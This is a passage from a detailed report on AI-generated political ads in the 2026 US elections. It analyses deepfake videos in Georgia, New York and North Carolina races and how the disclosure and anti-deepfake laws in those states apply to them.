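| Penalty | First offence a misdemeanour; after that a felony, with two to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000 | Fine of at least $10,000 for each violation |
| Enforcement | Prosecution only if the State Election Board recommends it; the person depicted may also seek a court order | The state's campaign finance commission |

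Another part of the bill would have lengthened sentences for certain crimes committed with AI, with at least six months' confinement for a misdemeanour. The list of crimes included fraudulent election interference but mistakenly cited the section number of Georgia's existing law against soliciting election fraud, an error that a defence lawyer could have raised in court.

### Whether the bill would have covered Collins's video

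SB 594 would not have taken effect until 1 July 2026, too late to apply to the November 2025 video. The House version of SB 9 is a better test because it would have been in force when Collins's campaign posted the video, if the Senate had accepted it in spring 2025 and the governor had signed it.

The criminal ban would not have applied because the campaign posted its video too early, 190 days before the primary on 19 May 2026. Both bills limit the ban to the 90 days before an election, although Murphy gave the window as 60 days. The 90-day window opened on 18 February for the primary and on 5 August for the general election. Georgia held local elections in November and December 2025, but the offence requires an attempt to influence the election in which the candidate is running, and Ossoff was not on those ballots.

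Jasmine Clark, a Democratic state representative, had predicted this gap when she voted against SB 9. She told Georgia Recorder that a rich campaign would have the rest of the year "to make deceptive materials about you", and asked how anyone could undo the damage.

If the campaign had posted the same video in September 2026 under such a law, the dispute would have been over whether it was satire. Collins's lawyers could have pointed to the spoof label and the absurd lines about Instagram. Prosecutors could have answered that the campaign chose a realistic portrait and a label that phone users could hardly see. A jury could reasonably have decided either way, and a conviction would have had to survive the kind of constitutional challenge that such laws have faced in other states.

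SB 9's labelling rule, unlike its criminal provision, had no 90-day limit and no exemption for satire. SB 9 was also stricter about labels than the 2026 bill. The label had to name the sponsor and the person impersonated, warn that the events might not have happened and disclose the use of AI, in text at least 30 percent as high as the picture. The small label on Collins's video would have fallen far short of these requirements, and the campaign would have faced a fine of at least $10,000.

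Collins could have disputed that a reasonable observer would think the video authentic, which the rule's definition of AI-generated media also requires. He could also have argued that federal campaign finance law, which overrides state law on federal elections in some respects, leaves Georgia no power to regulate a Senate candidate's ads. Even if both arguments failed, the video could have stayed online, because the bill let courts order an unlabelled ad taken down only if it also broke the criminal ban.

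A large label helps only people who see the ad itself. In December 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an attack ad on Ossoff presented by two AI-generated sportscasters, with a small AI disclaimer. Newsmax, a conservative outlet, wrote about the ad the next day without mentioning AI, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI is coming for your kids and votes. Georgia should act now* (2025). The criminal ban also does not cover the sportscasters, because it applies only to false depictions of real people.

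Without a deepfake law, Ossoff's main legal option was to sue for defamation. The *Sullivan* test would have been easy to meet, because the campaign wrote the words itself and knew he had not said them. The Supreme Court also held in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that an invented quotation can be defamatory. But Ossoff would still have had to show that reasonable viewers took the speech as real and that it harmed his reputation, and a lawsuit would probably have lasted past the election. There is no public sign that he filed one.

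## New York: Bruce Blakeman's videos of Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani

Bruce Blakeman routinely used AI videos in his campaign for governor of New York. Many of them mocked Governor Kathy Hochul together with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Blakeman posted the videos on his own accounts and defended them in person, whereas in Georgia a super PAC paid for the salon ads about Ossoff, so Mike Collins could keep some distance from them.

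### A video every twelve days

The Long Island newspaper Newsday identified at least 17 videos that Blakeman posted between 1 January and 17 July 2026 that appeared to contain AI-generated content. Some show Hochul and Mamdani as thieves, professional movers and basketball players.

A May cartoon in the style of *South Park* drew early criticism. It shows Hochul and Mamdani facing an angry town hall meeting about green energy mandates, and both speak in AI copies of their real voices. Mamdani calls higher utility costs "a good thing because they encourage behavior change". Hochul adds, "The transition may cause temporary hardship." Neither had said these things. According to City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026), the campaign added a "Made with AI" tag to its post on X only after the magazine asked about it, and the video itself still had no AI disclaimer.

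In early June, with the New York Knicks in the NBA Finals, Blakeman posted a clip of himself as a muscular Knicks player. He steals the ball from Hochul and Mamdani, then leaps over Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, to dunk. In *Blakeman and Trump’s anti-Hochul AI images are no slam dunk*, Campbell (2026) noted that Blakeman seems to score in the basket the two Democrats were attacking, and that the crowd's chant doesn't quite match his name. Donald Trump and Texas Governor Greg Abbott posted pictures of themselves dunking on Hochul around the same time.

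The basketball clip came from Walter Shub, a 40-year-old software engineer who supports Blakeman and makes AI videos in his spare time. He told Campbell that he abhors "deepfakes", by which he meant videos intended to trick viewers into believing someone had said something. He compared his work to political cartoons. His clip is also a deepfake in the broader sense, but he is right that hardly anyone would mistake it for a real game.

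The campaign labelled its videos inconsistently. Shub's clip had a small "AI" in the top right corner. Newsday found a disclosure at the end of many of the videos, but none on another basketball video that Blakeman posted on 13 June. The campaign did not answer the paper's questions about its policy. It is unclear which of the later videos carried a disclosure.

### Confession, robbery, poker and pills

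On 7 July Blakeman released a minute-long video in which a lifelike AI version of Hochul walks around New York and confesses to ruining it. *Bruce Blakeman Releases AI Kathy Hochul Campaign Ad* (2026), an article on Sean Hannity's website, which is friendly to Blakeman, describes the video scene by scene. The AI Hochul does nearly all the talking, and Mamdani plays no part in the scenes the article describes.

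In the video, Hochul starts in a hotel lobby full of immigrants waiting to check in and boasts of the "luxury accommodations" she has given them. In a park lined with homeless people, she says she raised taxes by $8 billion for "programs that matter, like free healthcare for sex workers". Among wind turbines, she says that foreign companies get the energy contracts and customers get higher bills, but "I get invited to all the best donor dinners now". She also says her administration raised tolls and fares more than 20 times to keep ordinary people off the roads and the subway.

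Outside a police precinct, she says the state ended cash bail to "stop punishing people who commit brutal crimes", and gestures towards a tattooed man she calls a "nice young man". He asks, "Want some crack?" The video ends with a campaign sign reading "Criminals, Cronies, and Illegal Immigrants for Hochul".

Each line puts a Republican criticism of Hochul's record into the first person, as Collins's campaign had done with its fake Ossoff speech. A politician might speak like the fake Ossoff in an unguarded moment, but no candidate would ask voters to keep New York "unsafe and unaffordable", as Hochul does in Blakeman's version.

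Another video expanded the closing sign's joke into a series of endorsements. Newsday describes three fictional characters professing support for Hochul: a drug dealer, an undocumented immigrant and an energy company's chief executive. The video again attacks Hochul over crime, immigration and energy contracts, using invented supporters much as attack ads have long used hired actors. Because the characters are fictional, their endorsements don't attribute words to any real person.

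By August, the videos also included one in which Hochul appears to rob a bank and another in which she and Mamdani gamble taxpayers' money at poker (Cruz, 2026, *Bruce Blakeman has defiant message for Dems angry about his AI ads*, New York Post). Cruz also gave the drug dealer's name, "White Boy Rej". It is unclear whether Hochul or Mamdani speaks in either video, but the point is clear without dialogue. The robbery presumably stands for taxation, and the poker game for reckless public spending. The poker video also suggests that the governor and the mayor are partners, because they are betting the same public money.

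On 1 September Blakeman posted a 43-second parody of American prescription drug commercials, which typically show cheerful people outdoors while a narrator lists alarming side effects. Cole (2026), in *The Republican Nominee for New York Governor Made a Creepy, AI-Generated Video*, says the video shows Hochul and Mamdani gardening together, riding bicycles and "vaguely colluding" to make the state unaffordable. In the accompanying post, Blakeman wrote that they were trying to cure the high cost of living with "delusion pills" and listed the side effects as 48 utility rate increases, higher taxes, uncontrolled spending and businesses leaving the state. He promised to end state income tax on the first $50,000 of a person's earnings and to halve utility bills.

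This video makes the fullest use of the pairing of Hochul and Mamdani. Its criticism is about the cost of living, but most of its images show the two as friends, and a viewer who forgot the rate increases would still remember the governor and the mayor cycling together.

The September parody brings the known total to at least 18 videos. The true number is probably higher, because Newsday's count stopped in mid-July and Blakeman vowed in August to continue.

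### Mostly posts, at little cost

The campaign seems to have released these videos mainly as ordinary posts, though news reports call them ads. Kovac (2026), in *State Democratic chair files complaint against Blakeman over AI campaign ads*, reports that they appeared on the campaign's social media accounts. No evidence so far shows that Blakeman bought television time for any of them, though he could have paid to promote some online.

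He did pay for other advertising, including a television ad that blamed Hochul for high utility bills and promised to cut electric bills in half. On 26 August he also launched a digital ad campaign about real remarks by Hochul about Black children and computer skills. His campaign said the remarks relied on racial stereotypes, according to *Blakeman launches digital ad targeting Hochul over remarks* (2026).

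No spending figure for the AI videos is public, but the sum was probably small. Blakeman's spokeswoman, Madison Spanodemos, confirmed to Campbell that Shub, who had made several of the other videos Blakeman shared, was a volunteer. Spanodemos called such supporters the campaign's "digital army". Posting the videos was free, so the Wesleyan Media Project's national totals, which leave out posts that nobody pays to promote, would exclude most or all of the series.

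Jay Jacobs, the chairman of the state Democratic Party, alleged in a complaint to the state elections board on 10 August that Blakeman was spending public matching funds on the AI videos. New York matches small donations to participating candidates with public money, and Blakeman had received millions of dollars this way after suing for access to the programme, as City & State's *State Democratic Party files formal complaint over Blakeman’s AI use* (2026) reported. If volunteers made most of the videos, however, little money went into making them.

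Low cost may explain why Blakeman relied so heavily on AI. ABC7 New York's *Bruce Blakeman faces backlash for AI political ads* (2026) noted that he might have less money than Hochul and that AI ads are cheaper. Peter Loge, who directs a project on ethics in political communication at George Washington University, told Newsday that candidates who expect to lose are more willing to try new techniques "because they've got nothing to lose".

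### Why Mamdani

A Republican needs large margins outside New York City to win a statewide election in New York. Mamdani looked useful for winning them because he was well known across the state and, after his election in November 2025, far more voters outside the city disliked him than liked him. Blakeman had already used him as a foil in his successful 2025 campaign for re-election as Nassau County executive.

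Hochul had in fact endorsed Mamdani in September 2025, only days after calling herself a "staunch capitalist" (Lichtenberg, 2025). Her campaign likewise tied Blakeman to Trump at every opportunity. Early in 2026, Newsday described the result as a "proxy campaign", in which each candidate seemed to be running against somebody else.

Michael Dawidziak, a Republican strategist on Long Island, told the paper that Blakeman hoped linking Hochul to the Democratic Party's left would hurt her in the suburbs. He doubted it would work, because voters "don't always connect the dots the way you want them to". One video makes the link explicit by showing Hochul and Mamdani playing poker together. Lawrence Levy of Hofstra University thought Mamdani had been an effective bogeyman in 2025 but might not be one in 2026, partly because Trump had met the new mayor and been friendly with him.

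Polls by the Siena Research Institute suggest that the strategy was more likely to work in the suburbs than upstate. The table shows the percentages of voters with favourable and unfavourable opinions.

| | Mamdani, November 2025 | Mamdani, August 2026 | Hochul, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 55–31 | 69–24 | 59–31 |
| Downstate suburbs | 31–49 | 34–60 | 40–57 |
| Upstate | 30–44 | 41–46 | 41–55 |
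| Whole state | 40–40 | 47–44 | 46–49 |

The November figures come from Siena Research Institute (2025) and the August figures from Siena Research Institute (2026). The two sets are not strictly comparable, because Siena had switched from polling registered voters to polling likely voters by August. The regional samples are also much smaller than the statewide one, so differences of a few points in them mean little.

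Pairing Hochul with Mamdani made sense in the suburbs, where his unfavourable rating reached 60 percent and exceeded his favourable rating by 26 points, against 17 for Hochul. Upstate, opinion of Mamdani had improved since November and was only slightly negative, while Hochul's unfavourable rating exceeded her favourable one by 14 points. If those numbers are roughly right, a video linking the two associated her with someone less unpopular there than she was.

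In December 2025, a month after the first poll, Mamdani's statewide rating had already risen to 46–31, which City & State (2025) took as a sign that the Republican strategy might not work. By August, Mamdani's socialism was a bigger liability than Mamdani himself. Siena found that the Democratic Socialists of America, the organisation he belongs to, had a rating of 30–47 statewide and 16–59 in the suburbs.

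Using AI carried its own risk, since in the same August poll 29 percent of likely voters had a favourable opinion of it and 52 percent an unfavourable one. Upstate, where 25 percent were favourable and 54 percent unfavourable, AI was much less popular than Mamdani. Suburban voters were the most hostile to Mamdani but also the most tolerant of AI, splitting evenly at 41 percent each, so they may have been the most receptive audience for the videos.

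Blakeman was already ahead in the suburbs, by 49 to 41 percent, but trailed 49 to 39 statewide, according to Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll Of Likely New York State Voters* (2026). Posts on a candidate's own accounts are also a poor way to reach one region. Many of those accounts' followers already support the candidate, and Dawidziak thought candidates use such foils partly to motivate the party's base.

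### "Everybody knows it's AI"

Blakeman defended the videos at a campaign stop in Queens on 10 August, the day of Jacobs's complaint. "Everybody knows it's AI, and it's funny — so what's your problem?" Cruz quoted him as saying. "Get a life." He had told ABC7 New York in July that politicians had used comedy since George Washington's time, and he compared his videos to the work of late-night comedians.

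The first half of that defence is reasonable for most of the videos. Viewers don't need a label to know that the Nassau County executive did not jump over the Manhattan district attorney, or that the governor did not introduce voters to a crack dealer. The drug commercial parodies a format nearly every American viewer knows. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told Newsday that he thought such ads were meant to provoke an emotional reaction, and that fooling voters is not their aim.

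The *South Park* video is harder to defend this way, even though its cartoon figures make it look the least realistic. The voices sound like Hochul and Mamdani, and the lines are things they might say, since officials do warn of short-term hardship when they defend energy policies. Sarah Steiner, an election lawyer, told City & State that an average viewer could take the speech for genuine audio set to animation.

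Viewers can recognise a video as AI and still think it is unfair. When ABC7 New York showed the ads to voters, one, Kylie Berg, objected that the campaign was "using AI to trick people" about what politicians believe.

Hochul's campaign called the videos "straight up lying" and nicknamed her opponent Bruce "Fakeman". It gave much the same statement to Newsday and ABC7 New York in July and to an Albany television station in September, so it was attacking the whole series rather than one video. The charge is silly when applied to the basketball clip, and Hochul did not treat that clip or the similar pictures from Trump and Abbott as lies. She joked to reporters that she was surprised to find Republicans "supportive of men and women competing in the same sport", a dig at their opposition to transgender women in women's sports.

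The charge is stronger against the July confession, because Blakeman repeated some of its claims himself. In the accompanying post, he wrote that Hochul had "ended cash bail so violent criminals walk free". That is a factual claim, not satire, and it is misleading. Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the bail law in 2019, when Hochul was lieutenant governor. It ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, but judges can still set bail for most violent felonies. As governor, Hochul has signed changes that give judges more discretion to set bail.

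The other claims range from exaggeration to fair criticism. New York City's government, not Hochul's, arranged most of the hotel rooms for migrants, though the state helped pay for them. The state's Public Service Commission approves the rate increases that utility companies request, but the governor nominates the commissioners, so a candidate can reasonably hold her responsible. A candidate can also reasonably hold her responsible for tax increases, because she signed increases in a payroll tax that supports public transport around New York City, although the $8 billion total depends on what one counts. A voter could object to all of these policies without believing that Hochul adopted them for the sake of donor dinners.

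The Hochul campaign's language was not especially careful either. Its statement said that she didn't need AI because Blakeman had done objectionable things "in real life", such as running "an armed MAGA militia". "MAGA militia" is an insulting name for a volunteer programme that Nassau County began in 2024, which recruited civilians with pistol licences to serve as special deputies in an emergency. The volunteers may carry guns. PoliticsNY's *Hochul campaign mocks Blakeman’s ‘armed MAGA militia’ in new attack ad* (2026) describes a satirical ad that her campaign made about the programme. Newsday found that Hochul's campaign had not used AI-generated figures in its ads.

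By early August, the accusation of lying had not given Hochul an advantage on honesty. In the Siena poll, 37 percent of likely voters called Blakeman honest and 32 percent said he was not, while Hochul's figures were 42 and 44 percent. About a quarter had not yet formed an opinion of Blakeman's honesty.

### The alliance in October

Hochul was keeping some distance from Mamdani while Blakeman's videos showed them as inseparable. In August, Hell Gate's *Hochul Heads Into Nail-Biter Reelection With...Criticism of Mamdani?* (2026) noted that she had been criticising the mayor, although they had worked well together up to a point. The bicycle ride video appeared less than two weeks later.

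In mid-October Mamdani released a television ad for Hochul. He called her "the real deal for New Yorkers" and Blakeman "a bad apple", and attacked Blakeman over Medicaid cuts, child care and cooperation with federal immigration officers, according to 710 WOR's *Mamdani Backs Hochul With New Campaign Ad* (2026). The ad coincided with a joint event in East New York, Brooklyn. Blakeman replied that neither Hochul nor Mamdani could be trusted on taxes or utility costs. He said he supported universal child care but questioned paying for it when parents were not working.

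Hochul and Mamdani then campaigned together, including at a rally in Brooklyn. They chose New York City, where more than two-thirds of likely voters had a favourable opinion of the mayor, a larger share than for Hochul. Mamdani could help her with Democrats who liked him better than her. But the city's stations also broadcast to Long Island and Westchester, so a television ad there risked reminding suburban voters of the partnership Blakeman had spent months advertising.

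"Kathy Hochul, she was out campaigning with Mamdani this week," Blakeman told a rally in Yorktown Heights, north of New York City, on 25 October. "And I say that's great." *Bruce Blakeman Calls Kathy Hochul a ‘Puppet’ of NYC Mayor Zohran Mamdani* (2026) reported that he went on to call her the mayor's "puppet".

The October appearances confirmed part of what the AI videos had implied. Hochul and Mamdani were political allies who wanted each other to succeed, and they agreed on child care. But the videos also showed them plotting to make the state unaffordable and gambling with public money, and a joint rally is not evidence of either. An endorsement also doesn't make a governor a puppet, particularly one who had been criticising the mayor two months earlier. Blakeman could still argue that Hochul was one, and he could now use real images of the two together instead of AI-generated ones.

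## New York: the election board complaint and the state's AI disclosure law

On 10 August 2026, Jay Jacobs, chairman of the state Democratic Party, asked the New York State Board of Elections to act against Blakeman over his AI videos. Jacobs relied on a 2024 law that requires a notice on some manipulated political media. The law covers less than his complaint implied, and there is no public sign that the Board ruled on the complaint before the election.

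### Jacobs's letter

Jacobs alleged that "a myriad" of Blakeman's ads manipulated Hochul's image "to say and do things that she has not", according to City & State, which saw the letter first. He added that, according to the media, the campaign did not consistently include the disclaimer the law requires. He does not name a specific video in the published passages of the letter.

That is a weakness, because whether a video needs a notice depends on how it looks and sounds. An investigator would first have had to choose which videos to examine. The published passages also stress that the scenes were invented, which is only part of the legal test. Cruz reported that Jacobs accused Blakeman of "misleading" voters into believing that Hochul had really said and done these things, but the passages do not explain why viewers would think any particular video was real.

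Jacobs asked the Board and the Public Campaign Finance Board, which runs the state's matching funds programme, to "take all steps" to apply the disclaimer rule consistently and keep public money out of ads that break it. In the published passages, he did not request a fine or the removal of any video.

Blakeman's spokeswoman, Madison Spanodemos, replied that Hochul was "begging Jay Jacobs to run interference" to distract voters from taxes and utility bills. The Board and Hochul's campaign declined to comment (Hughes, 2026, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*).

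Jacobs filed at least two other complaints against Blakeman that did not involve AI. WSKG's *NY Democrats file complaint over Blakeman-Trump event with Nassau County police* (2026) describes one that accused him of using county property and police for what amounted to a campaign rally with Trump. Another, filed in October, concerned his claims for matching funds.

### What the law requires

The rule is part of section 14-106 of the state's Election Law, and the New York State Senate's *Political communication* page gives the full text. It applies to "materially deceptive media", meaning an image, video, recording or text that meets three conditions:

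1. It is convincing enough to be "visually or audibly indistinguishable from reality to a reasonable person".
2. It depicts something that did not happen, or significantly alters something that did.
3. Someone made or altered it with software, AI or other technological means.

Under the first condition, which news coverage often leaves out, an AI-made cartoon that nobody could mistake for reality needs no notice. WSHU's *As Hochul posts AI images of herself* (2026), for example, says that state law requires campaigns to disclose when they use AI. The third condition is broad enough to include a photograph altered in ordinary editing software. Peter Loge of George Washington University would probably approve, since he told City & State that "the means of deception matters less than the deception itself".

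Any person, campaign, committee or other organisation that publishes a political communication containing such media must disclose this if they have "actual knowledge" that it is materially deceptive. The original wording, which the Washington Examiner quoted, also covered publishers who "should know". Lawmakers removed that phrase later in 2024.

The law does not define "political communication". The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that people generally understand the term to include digital advertisements, so a video on a campaign's own social media account probably counts.

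The notice must read "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated", with the appropriate word chosen. This wording does not mention AI. On visual media, the text must be easy for an average viewer to read, no smaller than any other text in the image or video, and in the same language. The law sets no minimum time on screen, whereas Georgia's failed SB 594 would have required a label for 30 percent of the ad. In a radio ad or automated phone call, a speaker must say the sentence at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than that.

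The law has four exemptions:

- satire and parody, which it does not define
- news organisations that show the material in their reporting and make clear that its authenticity is in doubt
- broadcasters and streaming services paid to run an ad, if they have disclaimer rules that match the law and gave them to the buyer
- websites, publications and platforms that carry media supplied by someone else

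A separate clause waives the labeling requirement where federal law forbids adding a label. This matters for television stations, which may not edit a candidate's own ads.

### Lawsuits and fines

A candidate whose voice or likeness appears in an unlabelled fake can ask the state Supreme Court, a trial court in New York, to stop its distribution. The candidate can also recover court costs and lawyers' fees, but the provision does not mention damages. Courts must give these cases priority. Before an election, a judge must grant a temporary order if the candidate is more likely than not to win the case and a workable remedy is still possible.

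A candidate who sues has to prove the use of materially deceptive media by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, which makes winning harder. Hochul could have sued, but there is no public sign that she did. A lawsuit would have drawn more attention to the videos, and a judge might have ruled that they were satire.

Mamdani was not a candidate in 2026, so he probably could not have used this provision. Jacobs could not have used it either, which may be why he went to the Board. Some states are less restrictive. In California, anyone can sue over a political deepfake, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an overview by the law firm Wiley Rein.

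The disclosure provision sets no fine of its own. A general rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Enforcement proceedings*, lets courts penalise campaign finance violations using amounts set in two subdivisions of another section. The first sets a penalty of up to $1,000 for failing to file a required statement and up to $10,000 for three or more failures in an election cycle, as quoted in *Johnson v McLaren* (Weinstein, 2025), a ruling by a state judge in Albany. The second covers contributions above the legal limit. Neither obviously fits a missing label, so a campaign that ignored the law risked a court order and a legal bill more than a large fine.

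### Attempts to change the law in 2026

In January, Hochul proposed a stricter law that would ban materially deceptive media in the 90 days before an election if the publisher meant to influence the result and lacked the written consent of the person shown. New York State's *Public Protection and General Government Article VII Legislation Memorandum in Support* explains that she also wanted such media to contain data identifying whoever created or altered it.

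Hochul put the proposal in her budget bill as Part S, but the legislature took it out. The final text, the New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026), lists Part S as "intentionally omitted". Hochul signed the bill on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). Her proposal would not have affected her own race, because it would have taken effect on 1 January 2027.

Hochul was using AI images herself at the time. In February her press office posted a mock concert poster titled "Wrath of Kath" with an AI-generated picture of her in a black leather jacket. Her spokesperson told Gothamist, in a column republished by WSHU, that such images were not campaign ads and that the ban would not have covered them. The images also showed Hochul rather than an opponent.

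Other bills made no more progress:

- The New York State Assembly's *A. 10715* (2026), introduced in March, proposed a similar ban with a longer period, starting when candidates can first collect petition signatures. It kept the exemption for satire and would also have taken effect in January 2027.
- A Senate bill to require data on the origin of images, audio and video in political ads went to the Rules Committee on 5 June, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *S 7963* (2025).
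- The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11646* (2026) page shows a bill introduced on 29 July, less than two weeks before Jacobs's complaint. It would have replaced the notice requirement with a ban and added fines of up to $10,000 per offence, plus three times what the offender spent on the media. It stayed in committee.

The 2024 text was therefore still the law when Blakeman posted his videos.

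### Applying the definition to two videos

The *South Park* video that Blakeman posted in May had no AI disclosure. The basketball clip by his supporter Walter Shub had a small "AI" in the corner. The table shows how the law applies to both.

| | *South Park* video | Shub's basketball clip |
|---|---|---|
| Made with software? | Yes | Yes |
| Depicts something that did not happen? | Yes | Yes |
| Could a reasonable person take it for real? | The pictures, no; the voices, possibly | Almost certainly not |
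| Satire or parody? | Disputed | Very probably |
| Notice required? | Possibly | Almost certainly not |
| Did the video contain the required sentence? | No | No |

Whether the *South Park* video needs a notice depends on its sound. Nobody would mistake the cartoon for film of a real meeting, but the definition covers media that is "visually or audibly" convincing, so a realistic voice is enough. Viewers of the real *South Park* expect actors to imitate famous people, and a court might decide that a reasonable person would assume the same of Blakeman's video, which would then need no notice. But if a reasonable person would take the voices for real recordings, as the election lawyer Sarah Steiner thought an average viewer might, the video would be materially deceptive.

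Even then, Blakeman could argue that the video was exempt as satire, which is what Spanodemos told City & State. Steiner replied that a campaign can't escape the law just by calling something parody. The law's definition already excludes media that fools nobody, so the exemption must protect some convincing fakes, but the statute gives no test for deciding which ones.

Blakeman could also dispute that his campaign had the knowledge the law requires. The campaign knew the voices were fake, but the law requires actual knowledge that the media was "materially deceptive", and he maintained that "everybody knows it's AI". A judge might well find this argument self-serving, but it would have been weaker under the original "should know" wording.

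If the video needed a notice, the campaign's later correction was inadequate. The "Made with AI" tag on its X post is not the required sentence and does not appear in the video, so anyone who downloaded the video and shared it elsewhere would have passed it on without a label.

Shub's clip is much easier to judge. However lifelike the players look, no reasonable person would believe that the governor and the mayor had played against Blakeman in an NBA game. The law therefore did not require a notice, and the "AI" label in the corner was voluntary. The label would not have been enough if the law had applied.

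The July video in which an AI-generated Hochul confesses to ruining New York falls between these two. She looks lifelike, but her confession is implausible. The statute doesn't make clear whether a court should judge only how real the images and voice seem, or also whether the scene is believable. If only the images and voice count, the video is probably materially deceptive and Blakeman would need the satire exemption. If the absurd script counts too, the video may fall outside the law.

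A label should not affect that classification. If adding a notice meant that a fake no longer counted as deceptive, no labelled video would have needed its label, and the law would be circular. The law sets no minimum time on screen, so a brief notice at the end could comply if its wording and size were right. Many of Blakeman's videos had their notices at the end, by which point many viewers would have scrolled past.

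### The public matching funds

Jacobs also accused the campaign of paying for the ads partly with public matching funds, using them "to support campaign activities that violate the Election Law", Cruz reported. The New York State Senate's *Use of public matching funds; qualified campaign expenditures* page supports his legal premise because it lists "an expenditure in violation of any law" among the things matching funds may not pay for.

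To prove the charge, investigators would have had to show that a particular video lacked a legally required notice, that the campaign spent money on it, and that the money was public. Volunteers made at least some of the videos, and the campaign could say that private donations had covered any costs. Its lawyers might also argue that the offence is publishing a video without a notice, not paying to make it.

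Still, this charge could have led to a clearer penalty than the missing labels. Violating the public financing rules carries a civil penalty of up to $15,000, according to Counsel Stack's *Enforcement and penalties for violations and other proceedings*.

The two parties had already been fighting over Blakeman's matching funds. The matching programme pays statewide candidates six dollars for each dollar of the first $250 that an eligible New York resident gives, up to $1,500 per donor. On 31 March the Public Campaign Finance Board disqualified Blakeman because he had left his running mate off a new form. Bloomberg Government's *NY GOP Governor Candidate Sues Board for Campaign Funding Loss* (2026) put the potential loss at up to $7 million. He later won access to the money.

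In his complaint of 7 October, Jacobs asked officials to withhold further payments while they checked Blakeman's claims. He cited an analysis by the news site New York Focus, which found that the campaign had requested more than $860,000 in matching funds for over 2,600 donations that appeared ineligible. *NY Democrats ask board to halt Blakeman campaign matching funds* (2026) stresses that the campaign is not known to have received the money it requested. The campaign said it had corrected the errors in amended reports, though New York Focus still found ineligible requests in them. The complaint is not evidence that public money paid for AI videos.

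### Why a ruling before the election was unlikely

Jacobs filed his AI complaint 85 days before the election, and the enforcement process is rarely that fast. The Board must send every complaint to its Division of Election Law Enforcement. The statute, reproduced on FindLaw, gives the division's head, the chief enforcement counsel, sole authority within the Board to investigate.

The counsel considers whether the allegations would amount to a violation if true, and whether credible evidence supports them. If not, the counsel dismisses the complaint by letter. If there is substantial reason to believe someone broke the law, the case can go to a hearing officer, whom the Board picks at random from an approved list. Justia's *Commencement of Election Law section 3-104 proceedings* shows that the notice of hearing must allow the accused at least 20 days. The hearing officer can dismiss the case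 after weighing whether the violation was trivial, whether the accused tried in good faith to correct it and whether they had committed similar violations before. The counsel can settle the case or take it to court only after the hearing officer's report. The statute sets no deadline for the counsel's initial decision on a complaint.

*Johnson v McLaren* is an example of how long enforcement can take. The chief enforcement counsel accused a political committee of failing to file 28 financial reports between May 2020 and October 2023. He went to court in January 2025, and Weinstein did not rule until late November, even though the committee never responded. Part of the delay came from a dispute over the counsel's powers. But the basic question was whether the committee had filed its reports, whereas Blakeman would have contested the meaning of a law that no court had yet interpreted.

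The division may have had no experience of enforcing the disclosure rule. In July it did not answer when Newsday asked whether it had investigated any violations. It may also have been cautious for political reasons. The New York City Bar Association's *Safeguarding New York’s Election* explains that the governor selects the chief enforcement counsel for a five-year term, subject to confirmation by both houses of the legislature. The governor can remove the counsel only for serious failings, but Blakeman would surely have attacked a quick ruling against him as a favour to Hochul.

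Blakeman does not appear to have changed his labelling in response to the complaint. A video he posted on the day Jacobs filed the complaint had no disclaimer, according to Kovac. Blakeman suggested to reporters that Democrats were complaining because the ads were "so effective", and three weeks later he posted the parody drug commercial.

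## North Carolina: Michael Lee's ad showing a contorted Jessica Bichler

In August 2026 Michael Lee, the Republican state senator for the Wilmington area, released a television ad with AI-generated video of his Democratic challenger, Jessica Bichler. Bichler owns a yoga studio, and the ad shows her in a pose no human body could hold. Lee's campaign labelled the video as AI, which Blakeman's campaign often failed to do, and hardly anyone could have mistaken the pose for real footage. The narration is harder to defend because it makes two factual claims about who is backing Bichler, one of which is probably false.

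### From a yoga class to an impossible pose

WHQR's *Sunday Edition*, a newsletter from Wilmington's public radio station, describes the ad, in which an AI-generated Bichler leads two other people through basic stretches. A narrator says that some liberals lean left and some "stretch all the way to woke", but that Bichler is "totally bonkers". She then sways in a cartoonish contortion, with a deranged expression and one leg coiled around her arm. In another shot she strikes a gong. The disclaimer reads, "You guessed it! AI was definitely used to generate these silly video clips."

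The fake yoga class is more believable than the contorted pose. Bichler works in a yoga studio, so a viewer could think the first few seconds were filmed there. That mistake would do little harm, because the viewer would only conclude that Bichler teaches yoga.

Bichler had already noticed AI images in campaign mailers. She told WHQR that she "honestly wasn't sure the person pictured was supposed to be me". A bad likeness may matter more in a state Senate race than in a race for governor. Most New Yorkers know what Kathy Hochul looks like, but many voters in a legislative district have never seen the challenger and would have nothing to compare an AI-made picture with.

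The ad also mocked a credential Bichler was campaigning on. Her ActBlue fundraising page, *Donate Now to Help Jessica Bichler Flip NC Senate District 7*, introduces her as a "longtime small business owner" who has spent over a decade supporting local families' health. Some people told WHQR that the ad unfairly disparaged her as a woman, a yoga instructor and a business owner. Others dismissed it as obvious parody, and a few found it funny.

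Money was probably not Lee's main reason for using AI. By the middle of the year he had raised $1,297,989 and Bichler $171,848, according to WHQR's *Deep Dive* (2026). Blakeman may have turned to AI because he had less to spend than Hochul, but Lee had raised more than seven times as much as his opponent and could have hired actors. He also had a lot to lose, since he was the Senate majority leader and hoped to become the chamber's next leader, according to Billman's *Michael Lee's Two-Front War* (2026) in the North Carolina magazine The Assembly. An AI-generated contortion may have been a good way to get attention. According to WHQR, people who had learned to tune out attack ads found this one harder to ignore.

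### The claim about defunding the police

The narrator says Bichler has the support of groups that would "defund the police, let criminals walk free, and give free healthcare to illegals". A brief reference on screen reads "American Friends Service Committee, 2/26". The American Friends Service Committee is a Philadelphia nonprofit that Quakers founded in 1917.

The ad is roughly right about some of the group's views. WHQR found that its goals include "the abolition of prisons, jails, and detention centers", which an opponent could fairly summarise as letting criminals walk free. In 2020, the group also argued for defunding the police. The healthcare charge is weaker, because the goals WHQR quotes for migrants are legal services, training, human rights monitoring and humanitarian relief, which fall short of free healthcare.

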